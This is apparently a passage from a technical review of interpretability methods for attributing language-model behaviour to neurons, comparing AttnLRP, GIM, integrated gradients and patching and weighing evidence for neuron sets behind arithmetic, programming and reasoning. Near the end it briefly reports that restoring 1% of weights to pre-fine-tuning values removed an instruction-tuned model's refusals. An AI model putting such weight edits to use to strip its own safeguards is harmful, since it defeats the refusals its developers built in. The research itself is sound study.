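| RelP, changed attention rule | Ordinary gradients | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | Half to each factor of a product | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | Half to each factor, softened softmax | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Activation patching | Direct intervention | 1.15 | 0.41 |

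The third and fourth rows differ only in whether relevance is halved at the two products inside attention, and halving it raises CPR from 0.85 to 1.32. Most of this improvement comes from cases where the version without halving was close to random, such as arithmetic in Llama. Without halving, each attention layer can pass back more relevance than it received. The excess probably builds up over many layers and assigns far too much relevance to some early components.

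Even on indirect-object sentences, RelP's CPR in GPT-2 Small was 0.25, no better than a random ranking. This is compatible with its correlation of 0.956, because the correlation compares components of one kind with each other, while a high CPR requires ranking heads and feed-forward layers correctly relative to each other. A method that scored every feed-forward layer ten times too high could have a perfect correlation among those layers and still produce a poor overall ranking.

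Activation patching itself also scored lower than AttnLRP, although it measures each component's effect directly. It replaces one component at a time, so it can miss groups of components that do the same job. A method that closely matches activation patching's results is therefore useful for predicting the effect of ablating one component, but it may not select a good set of components.

### GIM

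AttnLRP and ordinary gradients both lose relevance at the softmax when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, addresses this weakness.

GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but calculates the softmax's gradient as if all the attention logits were half as large, which moves the calculation to a steeper part of the curve. GIM also uses the half rule and a fixed normalising factor, but keeps the ordinary derivative for activation functions such as SiLU.

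Take the earlier head with values of 1 and −1, whose output has a relevance of 1. With attention logits of 5 and 0, its output is 0.987, and dividing by that output gives the first logit a relevance of 0.034 under AttnLRP. GIM would give it about 0.18. With logits of 10 and 0, GIM would raise the first logit's relevance from 0.0005 to 0.033. This is a large relative increase, but a head that attends almost entirely to one token still loses most of the relevance that reached its attention weights.

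In the comparison of heads and layers, GIM and AttnLRP were practically tied. Arora and colleagues didn't include GIM or RelP in their comparison of neurons. GIM might help most with neurons that control where a head attends, which AttnLRP tends to score too low, but scores averaged over whole tasks could easily hide such an improvement.

### Cost and accuracy

The methods differ enormously in cost. Suppose we want to rank the roughly 450,000 feed-forward neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 prompts:

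| Method | Passes through the model | Needs counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100 backward | No |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 100 backward and 100 extra forward | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 1,600 backward | No, if it starts from zero |
| Matryoshka attribution | About 5,000 backward | Yes |
| Activation patching | 45 million forward | Yes |

These counts leave out the forward pass that every backward pass requires. The figure for Matryoshka attribution is the training budget that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, and it doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Older learned masks can take much more compute because each training run targets one set size. In Arora and colleagues' tests on heads and layers, covering all the sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

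A method that needs less compute per prompt can also use more prompts. For neurons, Arora and colleagues ran AttnLRP for up to 5,000 passes, with one prompt pair each, and ran integrated gradients on 500 pairs, with 10 steps each. Integrated gradients still had better compactness, so the extra steps helped more than the extra pairs on these tasks.

AttnLRP is a good first choice for exploring many prompts or tracing a single answer, especially when there is no natural counterfactual. It also suits studies that will test neurons by setting them to zero. Integrated gradients is probably worth the extra compute when the aim is a short list of neurons and suitable counterfactuals are available. A learned ranking makes sense for a task that will be studied in detail, provided the training favours small sets of neurons. However, it gives each neuron one score for the whole task, so it can't explain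 an individual answer.

The best method can change with the model, and in the audit it changed even within the Llama family. A sensible approach is to rank the neurons with both AttnLRP and integrated gradients on a small number of prompts, ablate the same number of top-ranked neurons from each list, and use the method whose ablation has the larger effect on new prompts from the same task. With 100 prompts, the two rankings together take 1,700 backward passes, about a third of what training a learned ranking takes.

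## How far a set of neurons accounts for a capability

Suppose a ranking method picks out 100 neurons, and ablating them ruins a model's arithmetic on new prompts. Calling them the model's arithmetic neurons implies three things this result doesn't show: that another sample of prompts would have led to roughly the same neurons, that they do the same job when the wording of a question changes, and that they do little else. Most of the evidence on these points comes from studies that found neurons without AttnLRP, so it can show that such sets exist in language models, but not that AttnLRP would find them.

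### The addition neurons in Llama

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are probably the best example of a small set that accounts for a capability. Feucht and colleagues found them with distributed alignment search, which doesn't use attribution. This method trains a few directions in the residual stream until copying only the activations along those directions from one prompt into another changes the answer as predicted. They then kept the neurons whose output rows had more than 40% of their length in the directions that represent the sum, a cut-off they chose by eye.

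To test whether questions about months use addition, researchers copied these directions from months questions into ordinary addition prompts. When the directions came from "six months after August", for example, the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8). It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. When the directions came from months questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model can apparently add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

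The neurons' activations rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing just those two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. The researchers also rewrote the periodic directions to encode a different sum. On average this moved the answer as predicted, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and the intervention largely failed on some prompts.

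Showing that a neuron matters for addition doesn't establish what it computes, and researchers don't fully agree on how to describe such neurons. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) contrasts periodic accounts of addition with the view of Nikankin and colleagues, who think models use many heuristics instead of one definite algorithm. The two descriptions partly overlap, since a neuron with a period of 10 could also count as a heuristic for the last digit. But a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 isn't periodic.

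The ablation results for the other tasks are weaker than those for plain addition:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 1% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

With the neurons zeroed, the model still scores well above chance on every task and keeps more than half of its accuracy on hours, so other parts of the network must support some of the ability. When only the 28 neurons were kept, most of the extra errors in addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably also missed a few neurons.

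The interpretability company Goodfire suggests in *a geometric calculator* that a model adds numbers to work out a month because it has a limited number of parameters available during training. This is plausible, but the ablation and copying experiments don't test it.

### Finding the same neurons by attribution

The addition neurons give attribution methods a target. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons in layer 18 on 256 prompts for each task. They used the absolute value of input times gradient, not AttnLRP, to attribute the log probability of the model's top answer to these neurons.

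The 40 highest-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28 reference neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 random ones would usually include none. This is good evidence that a score that takes little compute can find neurons that a much more laborious method also selects.

The test was easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which layer to look in. For weekdays, 26 of the top 40 neurons were not in the reference set. Some may be false positives, and others may matter in ways the original selection didn't cover. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so no independent group has confirmed the match yet. The same test would be easy to run with AttnLRP.

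### Groups found without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues then looked for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do. On each of 10 million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer from 0 to 29. They linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the graph of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.

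They tested these groups on new prompts by measuring the KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions. A group passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions within some of its layers:

- Zeroing the group changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing almost all the feed-forward neurons in those layers also changes it a lot.
- Zeroing the same neurons but keeping the group changes it little (at most 0.2).

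The second condition matters because keeping a group of neurons active proves nothing if the prediction doesn't need their layers. In every test that zeroes whole layers, a few neurons that score highly on more than 20% of prompts stay active.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four of the always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

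For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed in at least one layer. For 3.3%, a group passed across at least 12 layers together. In a smaller experiment, real groups covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% for groups with shuffled members, so a fair amount of the basic coverage doesn't depend on finding the right group.

Most of these groups do something narrower than what people usually call a capability. A language model classified 42% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% as doing retrieval or computation. These few include a group of eight neurons for addition and a group of 42 neurons for multiplication. The model under study uses the multiplication group for explicit products, prime factors and unit conversions.

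The method uses only the last token position and places each neuron in one group at a time, so it will miss some small sets of neurons. The remaining prompts therefore don't show that other abilities are spread over huge numbers of neurons.

### Neurons for whole domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers much broader abilities. It uses attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code.

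For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of neurons in at least one of the two sets. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

They then ablated the neurons for one task and tested the model on the others:

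| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy loss on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The within-domain figures exclude the task used to select the neurons, so they show that neurons chosen on one task also matter for other tasks of the same kind.

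Shared vocabulary could explain some of the overlap, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent these words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other, which suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the overlap. GPT-2 is an imperfect control because it is also much smaller than the other models, but separate checks on the similarity of the prompts supported the same conclusion.

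This is the strongest evidence so far that large models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 23% of their neurons. Two formal reasoning tasks can therefore depend on mostly different top neurons, so a list made from one task is incomplete for the domain.

### Stability across samples and wordings

A few extreme prompts can push a neuron to the top of an average ranking. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a score that rewards consistency. At each token position, they measure how closely the direction of a neuron's output vector matches that of its layer's whole output. They average this over all positions and subtract a margin for uncertainty. The method needs no backward pass and doesn't trace any particular answer.

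Suppose one neuron contributes 2 at each of 100 positions, and another contributes 200 at one position and nothing at the others. Both average 2, but with the default settings the first scores about 1.9 and the second scores zero. CRANE's selection rule, which favours units that matter a lot on a few texts, could easily rank the second neuron higher. Neither choice is wrong, but saying that a neuron is used throughout the task is a different claim from saying that it is decisive on some prompts.

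Even with this score, the results depend on sample size. On programming problems with Qwen3-4B, the selected neurons' effect became more selective as the sample grew, but it fluctuated widely at small and medium sizes. The full set of 378 problems gave the best result.

The choice of token positions mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons on every token of the model's answers, zeroing the top 1% in each feed-forward layer cut accuracy on those problems from 82% to 3%. When they scored neurons on only the first token of each answer, accuracy fell only to 70%. If a capability takes many tokens to express, scores from one position can miss most of the neurons it depends on.

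Wording is a harder test than sample size. Feucht and colleagues tried two new wordings for each of their cyclic tasks:

| Wording | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, question and answer | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| Weekdays, a deadline | 41% | 41% | 22% |
| Months, a birthday | 51% | 52% | 34% |
| Months, a due date | 19% | 27% | 13% |
| Hours, a flight | 39% | 20% | 23% |
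| Hours, military time | 86% | 79% | 48% |

Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for all six wordings, which is strong evidence that they matter beyond the original prompts. But for the flight question, keeping only these neurons lowered accuracy about as much as zeroing them did. Other neurons in the layer must matter for that wording, so the set isn't always enough even within its own layer.

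### Neurons shared between capabilities

A set of neurons can be necessary for programming without being specific to it. Wang and colleagues ranked feed-forward neurons separately on maths problems, programming problems and ordinary Wikipedia text, then compared the top 1% in each layer. On average, 8.5% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the three lists appeared in all three. Random lists of the same size would share almost no neurons.

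These shared neurons can account for most of an ablation's effect. Zeroing the top five programming neurons in each feed-forward layer raised perplexity by 264% on programming problems, but by 741% on Wikipedia text. The researchers therefore also tried excluding neurons that scored highly on Wikipedia text. Zeroing the top 1% of the remaining neurons raised perplexity by 77% on programming problems, 24% on maths and 3% on Wikipedia text. Maths is the fairer control, because the Wikipedia figure is low partly as a result of filtering on the same kind of text.

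They ran AttnLRP with the same filter, starting from the answer token and averaging only positive relevance. The next table shows accuracy after zeroing the top 1% of programming neurons in each feed-forward layer, about 3,500 neurons in total.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | AttnLRP neurons zeroed | RACE neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 82% | 0% | 3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 84% | 3% | 1% |
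| MATH-500 (maths) | 94% | 61% | 85% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 87% | 35% | 75% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81% | 76% | 82% |

Both methods found neurons that the model needs for programming, but removing AttnLRP's set damaged maths more. This may partly be due to how the researchers averaged the scores, since dropping negative relevance raises the scores of neurons that help on some tokens and hurt on others. The comparison also doesn't include random sets of neurons.

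The modularity study found that programming, arithmetic and logic tasks share many neurons, so a correct list for programming might well include neurons for maths. Disabling the listed neurons could therefore damage maths even if the ranking is good. How specific a set looks depends heavily on how closely the control tasks resemble the target task.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested a very narrow behaviour: writing list comprehensions and similar one-line constructions in Python. Zeroing ten neurons per layer reduced the number of MBPP+ solutions containing these constructions from 55 to 16. Of those 16, 88% worked, compared with 93% before. They take this as evidence that the change mostly preserved the model's programming ability.

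However, the paper's examples include broken attempts, such as a function that should square every number in a list but returns `[num**2]`. This isn't a comprehension, so it counts toward neither the number of comprehensions nor their pass rate. The neurons may help the model write comprehensions correctly, not just choose to use them. The pass rate on all the problems would be a better check.

### Redundancy and compensation

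Shilov and colleagues measured how far neurons can stand in for one another in the group of six that responds to "an". They zeroed the other feed-forward neurons in its layers, apart from the always-active ones, then removed members of the group in every possible combination:

| Members removed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
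| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 preserves most of the capability when it is the only one left, but removing it alone changes almost nothing. The effect of removing one neuron varies a lot between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

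Compensation is a different problem, in which a later component changes its behaviour in response to the ablation and makes up for some of the loss. A researcher can detect this by ablating the neurons while holding every later component at its original activation. If the target output falls further than in an ordinary ablation, later components had been compensating.

Compensation can also make the wrong neurons look sufficient. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* argues that a search for the smallest working set under zero or average ablation may find a workaround rather than the mechanism the model normally uses. It recommends counterfactual replacement instead.

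This concern applies most to methods that learn a set of neurons by training on the damaged network. AttnLRP scores the intact network, so its ranking can't adapt to the damage.

### Neurons with mixed roles

Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. If one neuron helps with both subtraction and French spelling, zeroing it will harm both, and neither label alone will describe it. Replacing its activation with the value from a closely matched counterfactual input usually harms French spelling less, because the neuron's contribution to spelling stays about the same.

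A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of subjects can have a simple explanation, though. In the addition set, neuron 8409 shows the same activation pattern for "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", and it also activates for "seventeen hours after 16:00". The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3, and the neuron has a period of 10. Someone who read only the texts that activate it could easily conclude that it has several functions.

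Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative to neurons. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one responds to a single thing. For an autoencoder trained on a feed-forward layer's output, we can write

$$\text{output} = \sum_k f_k\,\mathbf{d}_k + \mathbf{e}, \qquad R_k = f_k\,(\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{c})$$

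where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, $\mathbf{d}_k$ is its direction and $\mathbf{e}$ is everything the features fail to reproduce. The coefficients $\mathbf{c}$ come from the same backward pass that scores neurons, so AttnLRP can rank features without any new rules. The error also receives relevance, $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{c}$. If that share is large, the features leave out much of what the model uses. Arora and colleagues likewise give the error its own score when they rank autoencoder features.

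It isn't clear that features are a better unit than neurons. Shilov and colleagues note that earlier work on subject–verb agreement found sets of neurons as small and faithful as sets of features. They add that autoencoders learn to reproduce activations, which isn't the same as capturing what the model computes with them. Wang and colleagues raise the practical objection that each layer needs its own autoencoder.

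Neurons are a reasonable default because they are part of the model and need no extra training. Autoencoder features are worth trying when the top neurons have no clear common role and a good autoencoder already exists for the layer.

### Transfer to new tasks and fine-tuned models

If a set of neurons carries a capability, neurons chosen on one task should also matter for other tasks that use it. The within-domain ablations in the modularity study show this, and Arora and colleagues report that their learned rankings also transfer between related tasks. Feucht and colleagues tested the addition neurons only on forward steps, not on questions such as "what month is four months before July?" or how many months separate two dates.

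A large effect on a new benchmark isn't always evidence of transfer. When Wang and colleagues zeroed five programming neurons per feed-forward layer, without the Wikipedia filter, accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 84% to 0%. But on MBPP+, the benchmark they had used to choose the neurons, accuracy fell only from 82% to 74%. If the model had lost the ability to program, both scores should have fallen sharply. The neurons may instead affect how the model handles the format of HumanEval+'s problems or answers.

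Findings about individual neurons don't transfer between separately trained models, because neuron 8409 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 8409 in another. A general pattern can still hold across models. The six models in the modularity study had similar overlaps between tasks, but Feucht and colleagues caution that their addition mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

Fine-tuning starts from the same neurons, so they can keep their roles. In CRANE's experiment, some of the units for Vietnamese still mattered most for Vietnamese in the chat version of the model. But fine-tuning can also change a behaviour through a small part of the network. Using learned rankings of individual weights, Arora and colleagues restored 1% of the weights in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to their values before fine-tuning. This removed the model's refusals while preserving its capabilities.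 A list of neurons made before fine-tuning therefore needs retesting afterwards.

### Older criticism of localisation

Earlier work on stored facts raised doubts about tying abilities to particular parts of a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores internal activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. They found that the results did not help in choosing which layer to edit to change the fact.

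One reply is that the two experiments test different things. Causal tracing is meant to find activations that the model uses, while an edit only has to override the answer at some point before the output. If so, successful editing or steering doesn't show where a model normally stores a fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues criticized the idea of knowledge neurons more directly in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They showed that the same editing methods could change grammatical behaviour, and argued that the patterns stored in feed-forward weights don't amount to knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that neurons selected for different phenomena overlap.

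Later studies answer part of this criticism. The modularity study found little overlap between domains, and ablating its language neurons barely affected reasoning. The addition experiments go further by predicting which wrong answer the model will give after a change. But these results concern grammar, reasoning and arithmetic. They don't show that a few neurons store a particular fact, so the objection to the name "knowledge neurons" still seems right.

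### What each claim needs

The table gives the evidence for each kind of claim about a neuron or set of neurons, with matched random sets as the comparison.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron scored highly on this prompt | The prompt, target output and rules, in enough detail to repeat the calculation | Repeating the calculation gives a low score |
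| This output depends on the neuron | Ablating it changes the target output more than ablating random neurons does | Ablating it has no extra effect, either alone or together with neurons that do the same job |
| The model needs the set for the capability | Ablating the set harms new prompts and new wordings much more than ablating random sets does | The harm is no greater than for random sets, or appears only with the original wording |
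| The set is enough within its layers | Performance survives when only the set remains in those layers, and collapses when the set goes too | Performance falls with the set in place, or survives without any neurons in those layers |
| The set is specific to the capability | Closely related control tasks keep their accuracy and their logit differences | A control task loses as much of its above-chance performance as the target task |
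| Two tasks use the same set | Neurons chosen on either task matter for both, compared with random sets | The lists overlap, but ablating the shared neurons harms only one task |
| The neurons compute a particular quantity | Changing their activations to encode another value produces the answer that value predicts | The answer becomes wrong in ways the value doesn't predict |
| The set keeps its role after fine-tuning | The same ablations, controls and random sets give similar results in the fine-tuned model | The set no longer harms the capability more than random sets do |
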